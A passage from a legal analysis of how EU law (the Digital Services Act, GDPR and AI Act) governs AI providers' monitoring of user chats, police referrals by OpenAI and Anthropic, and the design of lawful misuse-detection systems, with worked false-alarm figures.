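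Article 8 forbids public authorities to place intermediary services under a general obligation to monitor what they transmit or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. The services can still monitor voluntarily.

The Court of Justice developed the distinction under an older directive with the same rule. In 2012, it held in *SABAM v Netlog* (C-360/10) that a court could not order a social network to filter all its users' files indefinitely for pirated music. In 2019, it allowed an order in *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (C-18/18) to remove copies of a specific insult to an Austrian politician, along with posts that were essentially the same, because Facebook could find them automatically without making its own legal assessment. An order to block a known illegal image is close to the order allowed in *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, while an order to find everyone who may be planning a crime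 is much closer to the one rejected in *Netlog*.

Article 8 protects only intermediary services. If a provider wins the hosting dispute by showing that private conversations with its assistant are neither search nor hosting, it avoids Article 17 but also loses Article 8's protection against a law ordering it to scan every such conversation. Users would still have the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, under which a court would examine whether the scanning was proportionate.

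### Do the risk duties require scanning in practice?

Under Recital 30, providers should not face a general monitoring obligation, "neither de jure, nor de facto". Articles 34 and 35 do not order OpenAI to scan chats, but whether they require it de facto is a harder question. A company that faces annual audits and a fine of up to 6% of turnover may conclude that it has to scan, since it would struggle to show that it reduces the risk of people using ChatGPT to plan violence if it never looks for such use.

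That conclusion goes too far for the assessment in Article 34, because a company can measure a risk without identifying the people behind it. If one chat in 1,000 contained a request for weapon instructions, a random sample of 100,000 chats with names removed would include about 100 such chats, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a fifth. The company can also hire testers to try dangerous requests.

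Article 35 puts more pressure on the provider, because reducing a risk usually means intervening in individual chats. But it lists measures that a company "may" take, such as changing a service's design, terms or moderation, and leaves the choice to the company. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests works in every chat and needs no record of who asked. A filter that checks each answer involves more monitoring, but if it deletes the result whenever it finds nothing, it leaves no file on the user. The provider needs to connect what one person wrote on different days only to detect patterns across many messages, such as when a fraudster splits a request into harmless parts.

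The risk duties also count against intrusive monitoring. Article 34 of *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (FRA, 2022) lists negative effects on private life, data protection, freedom of expression and non-discrimination among the risks, so OpenAI must assess its own monitoring too. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that vetted researchers can request data to study these risks. These outsiders may eventually be able to examine how often the classifiers flag harmless people.

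Articles 34 and 35 therefore do not generally amount to a duty to monitor everyone. But if the Commission rejected every alternative and accepted only permanent scanning of all chats, OpenAI would have a strong argument that the decision breached Article 8, at least for the parts of ChatGPT that are intermediary services. The Commission could much more easily defend a demand to improve an existing filter.

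### What the AI Act asks for after release

Article 55 of the AI Act concerns general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model's capabilities are high enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including by testing it with adversarial prompts;
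- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that arise from its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The second and third duties continue after release. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how a company can fulfil them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Its safety chapter focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI.

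Signatories of the Code promise to monitor their models after release so that they can tell whether the risks are still acceptable. If a company runs its own product on the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it must monitor the model there too. The Code's example methods are user feedback, channels for reporting incidents, bug bounties, watching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and logging that preserves privacy, among others. Its separate list of possible safety measures includes monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs, which is what misuse classifiers do.

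The incident rules cover only serious incidents, which involve actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or major disruption of critical infrastructure. The attack plan in Case C is not yet such an incident, because nobody has been hurt. Under the Code, the first report is due between two and 15 days after the company learns of the model's involvement, depending on the harm. The report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, so the rules don't require the company to tell the police about a user.

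The AI Act and the DSA overlap for ChatGPT. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a company that manages the risks of a model embedded in a very large search engine under the DSA is presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties. The presumption does not hold if significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Help with designing a biological weapon might be such a risk, since the DSA was written mainly to address the spread of content.

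### Is any of this specific enough to scan everyone?

Article 55 is probably too vague to count as a legal obligation under the GDPR. It sets the goal of mitigating systemic risk but does not mention users' chats, and it allows very different ways of reaching that goal, from removing dangerous material from the training data to restricting who may use the model. A user who read the article could not tell that a company would search their messages, what it would search for or how long it would keep the results.

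The Code is more detailed, but it is voluntary. Companies that have not signed it can show compliance with Article 55 in other ways, and those that have signed can choose among the methods it lists. Signing is also a promise to follow a code, whereas the GDPR requires an obligation laid down by law.

Providers have a better argument that Article 55 requires monitoring for a few extreme dangers. Suppose tests show that a model can help an amateur produce a pathogen, and that users can bypass its safety training. Checking every relevant request and answer may then be the only effective mitigation left. Even then, the duty would support only a filter for that danger, not searches for fraud or a score kept on a user for years. Article 2(5) of the AI Act also preserves the DSA's chapter on liability, which contains Article 8, so the AI Office could not easily turn Article 55 into a general monitoring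 duty for services that the DSA protects.

The duties still matter when a provider relies on legitimate interest. They show that legislators consider it important to prevent serious misuse, and they give the provider documented evidence of a real danger, so a narrow, automatic scan for weapons or malware is easier to justify. The duties help much less in Case D, because nothing in either law suggests that a user's mood is a systemic risk, and because Article 34 would require a very large provider to count the intrusion into that user's private life among the risks it must reduce.

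## When a provider may or must tell the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police between July and September 2026. Rijo notes that the company did not say which countries' police received them, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, or how many led to an arrest. Reports of child abuse material are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 of them for the first half of 2026, all sent to NCMEC, the American clearing house. In the same six months, governments sent OpenAI 28 emergency requests for user data.

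Anthropic makes referrals too. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Claude chat that the company reported because a woman had allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a Florida sheriff's office. Deputies arrested her at home.

OpenAI says its referrals help disrupt violent plots, and cites a case from Brazil. Police there arrested a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly used ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. Rijo reports that OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and ordered him to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

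### How OpenAI's threshold changed

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a ChatGPT user in Canada. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. About eight months later, the user killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

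O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. She wrote that reviewers had looked at the account and had not identified "credible and imminent planning", but that OpenAI would refer the same account under the newer criteria.

OpenAI's published wording on police referrals has changed. In August 2025, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that the company "may" refer a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026, OpenAI wrote that it does notify the police of an imminent and credible risk, even if the user has not mentioned a target, a means and a time. The risk must still be imminent, but the company needs less detail to conclude that it is.

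O’Leary dated the work on the criteria to "several months ago", so at least part of it came before the shooting in February 2026. After the shooting, OpenAI promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, regular checks of the thresholds in its detection software, and better detection of banned users who return. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police published the attacker's name.

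British Columbia has since sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province alleges that reviewers recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders declined (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). No court has tested these allegations. The claim relies on California law, starting with a 1976 judgment about a psychotherapist's duty to warn, which no court has yet applied to an AI company.

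A Californian duty to warn would not give a provider a lawful ground in Europe, because only legal obligations under EU or member state law count under Article 6(3) of the GDPR. But the lawsuits give providers a financial reason to report doubtful cases everywhere, since a missed attack may cost a company far more than a mistaken report about someone harmless. The limits on referrals therefore have to come largely from data protection law.

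### Can reporting a crime be a company's own interest?

A referral to the police uses personal data, so it needs a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR. Recital 50 seems to supply one, because it describes telling the authorities about possible crimes or threats to public security as a legitimate interest of the company that holds the data, unless the company has a duty of secrecy.

The CJEU seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*. One of Meta's stated reasons for combining data about Facebook users was to share information with law enforcement. In paragraph 124, the Court held that sharing information to prevent, detect and prosecute crime cannot, in principle, be a legitimate interest of a private operator, because it is "unrelated to its economic and commercial activity". The Court added that a legal obligation could justify such processing.

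If the two texts conflict, the judgment prevails, since a recital only helps to interpret the law and the Court has the final say on its meaning. But paragraph 124 does not mention Recital 50, and the words "in principle" leave room for exceptions. There are at least three ways to reconcile the two texts.

The most convincing reading separates single reports from systematic collection. Recital 50 covers only individual cases, or several cases about the same crime or threat, whereas Meta was defending the routine collection of data about all its users. On this reading, a provider that comes across an attack plan may report it, but may not search everyone's chats to find suspects for the police. The difficulty is that the Court referred to *sharing* information as well as collecting it.

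It is also debatable whether OpenAI's referrals are individual cases. Staff examine each one separately, which favours OpenAI, but the referrals come from a permanent system that produces more than 200 in three months. A provider should therefore be able to justify its scanning on grounds other than the referrals, such as stopping its product from helping with violence. If it runs a classifier only to find people to report, Recital 50 is of little help.

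Another approach is to consider whether the crime concerns the company's own business. If the freelancer in Case B paid with stolen cards, the provider is a victim and its interest in going to the police is plainly commercial. If this reasoning covered every crime that might embarrass the provider, paragraph 124 would have almost no effect, because any company can claim that a murder planned with its product harms its business.

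A third approach is to rely on national law. Section 41 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 allows companies to use data for a new purpose where this is necessary and proportionate to prevent or investigate crime, and section 24 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act contains a similar rule. A provider could argue that it collected the chat lawfully and that these laws permit the change of purpose. However, both laws permit reports but create no legal obligation to make them. The CJEU has not decided whether such permission is enough after *Meta Platforms*.

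A provider cannot avoid the problem by relying on the interests of the police. The Dutch data protection authority rejected that argument when it fined Clearview AI more than €30 million in September 2024. Clearview, which sells access to a database of faces, had invoked the interests of organisations that might use the database, including overwhelmed law enforcement authorities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The authority replied that fighting crime and tracing victims are public duties, which do not count as a third party's legitimate interest. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interest to carry out those duties themselves.

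Clearview had a much weaker case than a provider reporting one planned attack would have, because its whole business depended on collecting faces in bulk. The people a user threatens also have their own interest in staying alive, separate from the state's interest in fighting crime. The Dutch reasoning does not clearly exclude that interest, but the GDPR has a more suitable ground for protecting it.

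### When someone's life is in danger

Article 6(1)(d) allows processing that is necessary to protect the vital interests of the user or another person. Recital 46 says a company should use this ground to protect another person only if it plainly has no other legal ground. The uncertainty over legitimate interest makes that condition easier to meet.

In *Meta Platforms*, the Court also held that a commercial social network cannot rely on vital interests in a purely abstract and preventive manner to justify its data processing. This rules out vital interests as a justification for scanning millions of chats on the chance of saving a life, but leaves it available for telling the police about a user who has named a school and a date for an attack, because that danger is concrete.

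However, this ground covers a threat to kill but not a plan to steal cars. To report a crime that endangers nobody's life, a provider that is not a victim has to rely on Recital 50 or on national law, so the conflict with paragraph 124 matters most for these crimes.

Article 9, which governs sensitive data, has its own exception for vital interests, but it applies only if the person the data is about is physically or legally incapable of giving consent. It does not cover a suspect who would simply refuse. The provider should therefore leave a user's diagnosis out of its report unless the police need it to prevent the attack. If they do, section 41 of the Irish Act is useful because it expressly covers sensitive data.

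If a provider learns that a user intends to take their own life, Article 6(1)(d) could also justify a call to the emergency services, because it covers the user's life as well as other people's. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The GDPR allows this policy too, because Article 6 permits processing but does not require it.

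### What a hosting service must report

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act makes reporting mandatory rather than optional when a hosting service becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime "involving a threat to the life or safety" of a person. The service must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities and provide all the relevant information it has. This duty applies whether the crime has already happened, is in progress or is likely to happen.

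Where Article 18 applies, the conflict over legitimate interest largely disappears because the provider can rely on its legal obligation under Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR, as paragraph 124 allows.

Article 18's threshold is lower than OpenAI's in one respect, because it does not require the danger to be imminent. Suppose a user discusses in detail how to poison a relative next summer. OpenAI might conclude that the risk is credible but not imminent, while Article 18 would require a report if the chats gave rise to a suspicion that the crime was likely. If the Tumbler Ridge account had belonged to a user in the EU, the absence of imminent planning would not have settled whether OpenAI had to report it. The duty would have depended on whether the chats gave OpenAI's staff reason to suspect a future attack, which is in dispute in the American lawsuits.

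Article 18 does not cover most fraud or copyright infringement, because they do not threaten anyone's safety. Recital 56 gives human trafficking, child sexual abuse and terrorism as examples of crimes that Article 18 covers.

The duty in Article 18 of the Digital Services Act binds only hosting services, and it is unresolved whether saving chats makes an assistant a hosting service. ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine is not enough to make it one. However, OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* states that the company's Irish entity publishes the report under Articles 15 and 24 of the Act. Article 24 is mainly about online platforms, which are hosting services by definition. OpenAI therefore appears to accept that at least part of ChatGPT is hosting, most plausibly the catalogue of custom GPTs, but this does not establish that Article 18 covers private conversations.

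It is also unclear when a provider "becomes aware" of a threat. If a classifier's score were enough, the provider might have to report thousands of people whose chats nobody had read. But a provider could avoid the duty by not reviewing flagged chats if only a reviewer's knowledge counted.

In *L'Oréal v eBay* (C-324/09), a 2011 case about counterfeit goods, the CJEU treated a company as aware of illegal sales if it knew facts that should have led a diligent business to recognise them, which could include facts from its own investigations. The case concerned liability, not reports to the police, but the same approach would work here. A score alone would not make a provider aware, but a provider that left its most alarming flags unread for weeks could not claim to be unaware.

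### A duty to report is not a duty to predict

The crime-prediction ban can cover a company that the law requires to assess who may commit a crime (Commission guidelines, paragraph 209). Article 18 might seem to require every hosting service to make such assessments, because it refers to crimes that are "likely to take place".

The argument has some force, because deciding whether an attack is likely requires a prediction. But the duty under Article 18 begins only once the provider has information that gives rise to a suspicion. Unlike a bank, which must screen its customers before it suspects any of them, a hosting service could comply by passing on a threat that another user reported. Predictive software is not objectively necessary for that, and the Digital Services Act neither requires general monitoring nor provides a legal basis for profiling users to find criminals.

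Article 18 therefore does not, by itself, require a provider to predict crime. The answer would be less certain if a provider built a model to score every user's likelihood of violence and cited Article 18 as the reason, because it would be claiming a legal obligation that it does not have.

Even if a court took the opposite view, a provider could still lawfully report an explicit plan that a reviewer had read, so the wider interpretation of Article 18 would mainly affect models like the one in Case D.

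### National duties to report crimes

Some countries require everyone to report certain crimes. Germany's law is particularly relevant because the country has many users, and Ireland's because the largest providers have subsidiaries there.

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Hosting services | Suspicion of a crime threatening life or safety | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
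| German Criminal Code, section 138 | Anyone | Credible knowledge of a planned murder or other listed crime, while someone can still prevent it | Five years in prison |
| Irish Offences against the State (Amendment) Act 1998, section 9 | Anyone | Information that the person knows or believes could materially help to prevent a serious offence or catch the offender | Five years in prison |

Neither national rule depends on whether an AI assistant is a hosting service, so they could require a report even if Article 18 did not. Both rules depend on what someone knows or believes, and they do not require anyone to look for crimes.

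The German rule applies only to someone with credible knowledge of a plan, whereas Article 18 requires only suspicion. A person can comply with the German rule by warning the intended victim instead of the authorities. Individuals can be imprisoned for breaking it, so the person at risk would be the reviewer who read the plan or a manager who stopped the report. It is uncertain whether the rule applies to a reviewer who works in Dublin or San Francisco.

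The Irish rule fits staff in Dublin better, and it exempts people who have a reasonable excuse for staying silent. The Irish parliament must renew it periodically to keep it in force. A court would have to decide whether it covers an attack planned in another country. A provider that cites either law as its legal basis under the GDPR should check that the law binds the company and not only its employees.

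### Reports to police outside the EU

In April 2026, a French police tactical unit arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Particle News' *FBI flag of ChatGPT threat leads to RAID arrest in Strasbourg* says the FBI detected the threat and alerted the French authorities through their portal for illegal online content. It does not mention a report by OpenAI. The police found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because the man had only asked an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems and was involuntarily hospitalised after leaving custody.

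Article 18 requires the provider to inform the authorities of a member state concerned, so sending such a report to the FBI does not satisfy it, even if the FBI then tells the French police. A member state is concerned if the crime may take place there, or if the suspect or victim lives or is located there. If the provider cannot identify that country with reasonable certainty, it must tell the police where it is established (Ireland, for an Irish subsidiary), Europol, the EU's police agency, or both.

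Reports to NCMEC raise the same problem. American law requires American companies to report child abuse material to NCMEC, which forwards the reports to police around the world. But NCMEC is a private organisation in the United States, so on a strict reading, a provider that informs only NCMEC has not informed the authorities of a member state.

Sending a European user's data to foreign police also requires a basis under the GDPR's rules on international transfers. Article 48 restricts compliance with foreign court orders and official demands. According to OpenAI (2025), the company answers government requests only under valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. A voluntary referral does not answer any demand, so the provider usually has to look to the exceptions in Article 49:

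- The exception for vital interests again requires that the person whose data the provider sends be incapable of giving consent, so it rarely fits a suspect.
- The exception for important reasons of public interest requires an interest recognised in EU or member state law. Preventing a murder or a terrorist attack should qualify if the transfer is really necessary.
- The exception for compelling legitimate interests applies only as a last resort. The provider must inform the data protection authority and the user, and it faces the objection from *Meta Platforms* as well.

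The Irish subsidiary may already have sent chats to its parent company in the United States by the time a reviewer reads them. Many companies use the Commission's standard contractual clauses for such transfers. Those clauses let the recipient pass data on when necessary to protect someone's vital interests, even if the suspect is capable of consenting. They can therefore support an emergency report to the FBI, but not a routine practice of sending it every European case.

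Whether it is necessary to give a chat to American police depends largely on where the danger is. If a user in Lyon plans to attack a school there, the French police can act on their own and the FBI doesn't need the chat. If the school is in Chicago, American police may be the only ones who can protect it, so the provider should tell them. Article 18 may also require a report to the French authorities, because the suspect is in France.

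### The attack plan and the gloomy user

In Case C, a user describes a plan to attack a named place on a named date, and a reviewer takes it seriously. If the assistant is a hosting service, the provider must report the plan promptly. Otherwise, the provider may still report it to protect the vital interests of the people at that place, and a national law may require the provider or its staff to do so. The dispute over Recital 50 hardly matters here, because the provider doesn't need to rely on legitimate interest to justify the report.

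The report should go to the police in the country concerned and describe the plan as a suspicion. It should include ChatGPT's or Claude's replies, which the Brazilian farmer's lawyer found missing, because they can show whether the user or the assistant introduced an idea. A novel chapter from the same week would also be relevant, since it might show that the plan is fiction. Messages about the user's divorce would normally be irrelevant.

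The provider does not have to warn the user beforehand if its privacy notice already lists referrals to the police as a purpose. Article 13(3) of the GDPR requires companies to inform people before using their data for a new purpose, so a provider that left referrals out of its notice would have to either tell the suspect first or breach the GDPR.

If the reviewer concludes that the plan is part of a story, there is no suspicion to report. A provider that forwarded it anyway to avoid a lawsuit could not claim that the report was necessary to protect anyone.

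In Case D, the provider has only a prediction drawn from the user's mood and interests. Article 18 requires a suspicion of a criminal offence, and a score that would be wrong about the great majority of people it flagged does not identify an offence. The German and Irish duties do not apply either, because nobody at the company knows of a plan or has information that could help prevent a specific crime.

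The provider in Case D therefore has no duty to report the user, and probably no right to. It cannot rely on vital interests to report an abstract danger, and Recital 50, even read generously, covers only possible criminal acts and threats to public security.

The provider can, however, report the user if they write that they have bought a rifle and will take it to their former school on Monday. A reviewer then has a statement that the police can check, and the reasons for reporting are the same as in Case C. The provider should send the police that statement and its context, but not the months of mood scores.

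## How a monitoring system can be built to comply

A provider settles much of its legal position when it designs the system and decides what to look for, what to store and when a person takes over. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, says in *What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?* that companies should check each stage of moderation separately for automated decisions with significant effects. That makes sense under EU law too, because one system can contain both a harmless filter and an unlawful ban.

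### Four designs compared

| Design | Legal exposure | Speed | Cost | Harm it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse single messages and keep no score | Lowest, though scanning still needs a lawful ground | Immediate | Low, mostly computing | Misuse spread over several messages or accounts |
| Suspend automatically, then review promptly | Highest, because the suspension may itself need an Article 22 exception | Immediate | High, because reviewers must always be available | Whatever the classifier misses |
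| Review before every closure | Low if the review is meaningful | Hours or days | Highest | Damage done while a case waits |
| Analyse aggregated data and open identities only on a specific ground | Low for the statistics, higher once staff open an account | Days or weeks | Moderate | Individuals whose plans resemble nobody else's |

Refusing single messages is the safest design legally, because the provider neither evaluates the user nor takes anything lasting away from them. Mistakes also do little damage, since a user whose message is wrongly refused loses only one answer. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), which introduces an analysis tool of that name, reports that the company's classifiers sometimes wrongly flagged job seekers' questions about their own CVs, programming questions about network security, and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons.

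The design cannot detect misuse that no single message reveals. In September 2024, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts that wrote spam to manipulate search rankings. No individual conversation broke the company's rules, so a filter that checked each message alone would have missed the network.

Automatic suspension can stop a hijacked account within seconds, but it also harms honest users before anyone has heard their side. After the Dutch fine against Uber, a provider should also expect to need an exception under Article 22. The UK's ICO accepts that the contract exception may cover software that enforces terms of service, and says "necessary" means more than useful but not absolutely essential. The CJEU's test of contractual necessity is stricter, so a provider should not reuse its UK analysis for EU users.

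A suspension is easier to defend if it has an end date. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act lets online platforms suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only for a reasonable period, as the EDPB stressed in its 2025 draft guidelines. Suspended users also keep their GDPR rights, including the right to take their data elsewhere. An AI provider could likewise let suspended users download their chats, and automatically reopen an account if the user objects and nobody reviews the case within 24 hours. If full access would be dangerous, the provider could reopen the account without the risky function.

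Human review before every account closure most closely resembles the procedure OpenAI described in April 2026. It protects users from wrong decisions, but it requires employees to read more of their private chats. *Clio* (2024), the research paper on Anthropic's tool, notes that reviewers may see distressing content and that no human team could analyse the millions of messages sent each day. Flagged chats are far fewer, but they are likely to include the most distressing ones.

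When an upload exactly matches a known illegal file, a provider can block the file at once and still have someone review the case before closing the account. In the ICO's view, removing such material need not be a solely automated decision, because people have already decided that it is illegal. That reasoning supports blocking the file more strongly than closing the account, since nobody has checked whether the account holder or a hijacker uploaded it. The Amsterdam court in *Mekić* also refused to count people's earlier work setting a system's parameters as human involvement.

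### How analysis of aggregated data works

Clio, which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, is a published example of the fourth design. Claude carries out all four steps:

1. It extracts attributes from each conversation, such as the topic, the language and the number of turns.
2. It groups similar conversations.
3. It gives each group a title and a summary that leave out private information.
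4. It arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Analysts see only groups above a minimum number of users or conversations, and Claude checks the summaries for identifying details first.

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, its safety team can also identify and review individual accounts if a group has a title such as "generate misleading content for campaign fundraising emails". Anthropic restricts this to employees with a legitimate need, and in December 2024 it did not use Clio's results for automated enforcement.

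Because the provider can trace a group back to accounts, the underlying data probably remain personal data for the provider, even if the summary looks anonymous. Claude also has to process whole conversations to extract the attributes, so the provider needs a lawful ground for that step, as for any other scan. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which the Board has put out for consultation, address when data count as anonymous.

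A specific ground for revealing users' identities should concern what their conversations have in common, not what the users are like. For example, an employee could ask to identify the owners of forty accounts because they all requested invoices from the same fake template, but not because they all sound bitter. The employee should record the suspected breach and the accounts involved, and a colleague should approve the request.

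The weakness of this design is that it can miss a lone attacker. The minimum group size is meant to hide topics that only a few people discuss, and a plan to attack one particular school is such a topic.

The best system therefore combines the designs. It refuses dangerous requests message by message and searches aggregated data for spam and fraud networks. A person reviews every account closure, except for bulk spam accounts whose owners never answer a suspension notice. The system suspends accounts automatically only in emergencies such as account hijacking, and it sends explicit plans for violence to reviewers.

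### An invented example: 100 users among 10 million

Because attacks are rare, false alarms largely determine how much human review a provider needs. Suppose an assistant has 10 million users, of whom 100 are planning violence, and that in one week a classifier flags 95% of those 100 and 0.1% of everyone else. That gives 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the flags are correct.

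At five minutes per flag, review takes about 841 hours, a week's work for 21 full-time reviewers. If the provider suspended every flagged account before review, about 10,000 harmless users would lose access, many of them for days. Clearing the queue in one eight-hour day would take 105 reviewers.

At 20 seconds per flag, the work takes 56 hours, which two people could do in a week. But in 20 seconds a reviewer can read only a score and a highlighted sentence, not the conversation that shows whether the sentence comes from a novel. According to the EDPB's 2025 draft, a decision to remove content is still solely automated if the reviewer "draws strongly" on the software's recommendation. A reviewer with 20 seconds has little else to rely on, so the provider would pay for human review without getting its legal benefit.

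Careful reviewers make mistakes too. If they confirmed all 95 real plans and 1% of the false flags, about 100 harmless users would make up more than half of the confirmed cases.

A second screening stage can shrink the queue. A slower model reads the conversation around each flag and looks for concrete details, such as a target, a date or a weapon, and for signs that the text is fiction. The table compares two invented settings. The cautious setting drops 80% of the false flags and 5% of the real ones, while the strict setting drops 95% of the false flags and 20% of the real ones.

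| | Flags to review | Real plans among them | Share of flags that are right | Real plans missed | Review time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second stage | 10,095 | 95 | 0.9% | 5 | 841 hours |
| Cautious second stage | about 2,090 | about 90 | 4% | about 10 | 174 hours |
| Strict second stage | about 576 | 76 | 13% | 24 | 48 hours |

The strict setting needs about three fewer full-time reviewers than the cautious one, but it misses 14 more people who are planning violence. If cost were the only drawback, the provider should clearly hire the three reviewers. But under the cautious setting, employees also read the private chats of 1,500 more harmless people every week, and the provider has to weigh that intrusion under the GDPR. The cautious setting is still the better choice in this example, because a brief, confidential reading does much less harm than a missed attack.

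The second stage raises few problems under Article 22, since dropping a flag takes nothing away from the user. However, it reads more of each flagged conversation. It must look for facts about a plan, because a second model that kept flags when the user seemed unstable would bring back the personality assessment that the first model avoided.

It is difficult to check what the second stage wrongly discards. Under the strict setting, it discards about 9,500 flags, including 19 real plans. A random sample of 500 discarded flags would take 42 hours to read and would contain, on average, one real plan, which is too few to estimate the number missed. Test conversations written by specialists would reveal more, although invented plans may differ from real ones.

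### Eight controls

The combined system needs controls that keep its parts within their legal limits and let the provider prove it.

| Control | Main legal risk it reduces |
|---|---|
| 1. A written purpose for each classifier | The crime-prediction ban; reuse of data for an incompatible purpose |
| 2. No personality or demographic traits | The bans on crime prediction and social scoring; discrimination |
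| 3. Recorded facts behind each flag | Predictions based solely on profiling; decisions nobody can explain |
| 4. Reviewers who can overturn the software | Solely automated decisions |
| 5. Override rates | Human review that the provider cannot prove was meaningful |
| 6. An impact assessment | A breach of Article 35 GDPR; monitoring that is not necessary or proportionate |
| 7. Appeals | Missing safeguards for automated decisions; inaccurate data |
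| 8. A separate team for referrals | Safety monitoring that turns into crime prediction; unlawful reports to the police |

A written purpose should be narrow enough to exclude some uses. "Detect requests for practical help with an attack, so that the assistant can refuse them" is narrow enough, but "identify dangerous users" comes close to what the crime-prediction ban forbids. The training labels should match the stated purpose, because a regulator can compare them. If another team later wants to use the results to rank users for closer monitoring, it needs a new purpose and a new legal check.

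A language model can infer traits such as age and nationality from names, dialect or religious phrases, even after the provider deletes those traits from the data. The provider can test whether this affects its classifier by using pairs of invented messages that contain the same request but differ in one such detail. If the classifier flags 3% of harmless questions about fertiliser when the writer has a German name and 9% when the name is Arabic, the provider needs to retrain it. Because the messages are invented, the provider does not have to collect real users' ethnicity or religion for the test.

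Each flag's record should contain the relevant passage, its date, the rule it may break and any sign of an innocent explanation. Storing text conflicts with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, so the provider should keep only as much context as a reviewer needs and delete the score along with the text.

### Reviewers and override rates

Reviewers' formal authority to overrule the software has little effect if managers reward them for speed or question every account they leave open. A provider can help reviewers judge independently by showing them the score only after they have read the conversation and noted an opinion.

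The override rate is the share of the software's flags or proposed sanctions that reviewers reject. The right rate depends on how often the classifier's flags are correct. In the invented example, careful reviewers would reject about 99% of the flags if there were no second stage, and 87% of those that passed a strict one. If they rejected only 5%, they would be confirming thousands of false alarms. But careful reviewers should reject 5% of the flags from a fraud classifier that flags correctly 95% of the time.

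A provider therefore has to compare the override rate with an independent estimate of the classifier's accuracy. It can ask a second reviewer to assess a sample without seeing the score or the first decision, or it can add chats whose correct classification it already knows to the queue. If reviewers confirm 40 of 200 flags that the provider knows to be false, they are probably trusting the software too much. Separate figures for each language and each reviewer can show which languages or reviewers are affected.

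Override rates don't measure misuse that the classifier never flagged. Anthropic used Clio to look for such gaps and found that its existing systems sometimes missed harmful content when users asked for a translation. Across groups of conversations, Clio's ratings and those of the existing systems had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect linear match, so they broadly agreed but differed often enough to make the comparison useful.

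Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish reviewers' override rates, but Anthropic publishes the results of appeals against bans. Users won about 4% of appeals in the second half of 2024 (1,500 of 36,000; Anthropic, 2025) and about 3% a year later (1,700 of 52,000; Anthropic, 2026). In the first half of 2026, the share rose to more than 10%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, judged appeals more generously or banned different kinds of users. Override rates from before the bans would help to distinguish these explanations.

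### The impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to write a data protection impact assessment, which reviews the risks, before it starts processing personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The provider should therefore draft the assessment when it writes down the classifiers' purposes, before the first scan.

Misuse monitoring almost certainly needs a data protection impact assessment. The EDPB's 2025 draft guidelines list several warning signs that searches for illegal content are likely to show, including scoring, systematic monitoring and automated decisions with significant effects. In both the draft and the final guidelines, the EDPB also considers an assessment likely to be mandatory if a very large search engine identifies systemic risks under the Digital Services Act, a point that matters for ChatGPT.

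Under Article 35(7), the assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, examine whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people and the measures to address those risks. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form for AI systems, has separate sections on sensitive data, crime data, accuracy and the views of the people affected. The section on crime data is particularly useful for misuse monitoring because completing it requires the provider to decide whether its flags are crime data before it has stored many of them.

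A company cannot comply just by rating its own risks as low. *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the football club FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks low and still received a fine under Article 35. If an AI provider's classifier is wrong about 0.1% of users, an honest assessment would also state that this means 10,000 people a week and describe what happens to each of them, because the percentage alone could make the monitoring look harmless. The assessment would also compare the cautious and strict settings and explain the provider's choice.

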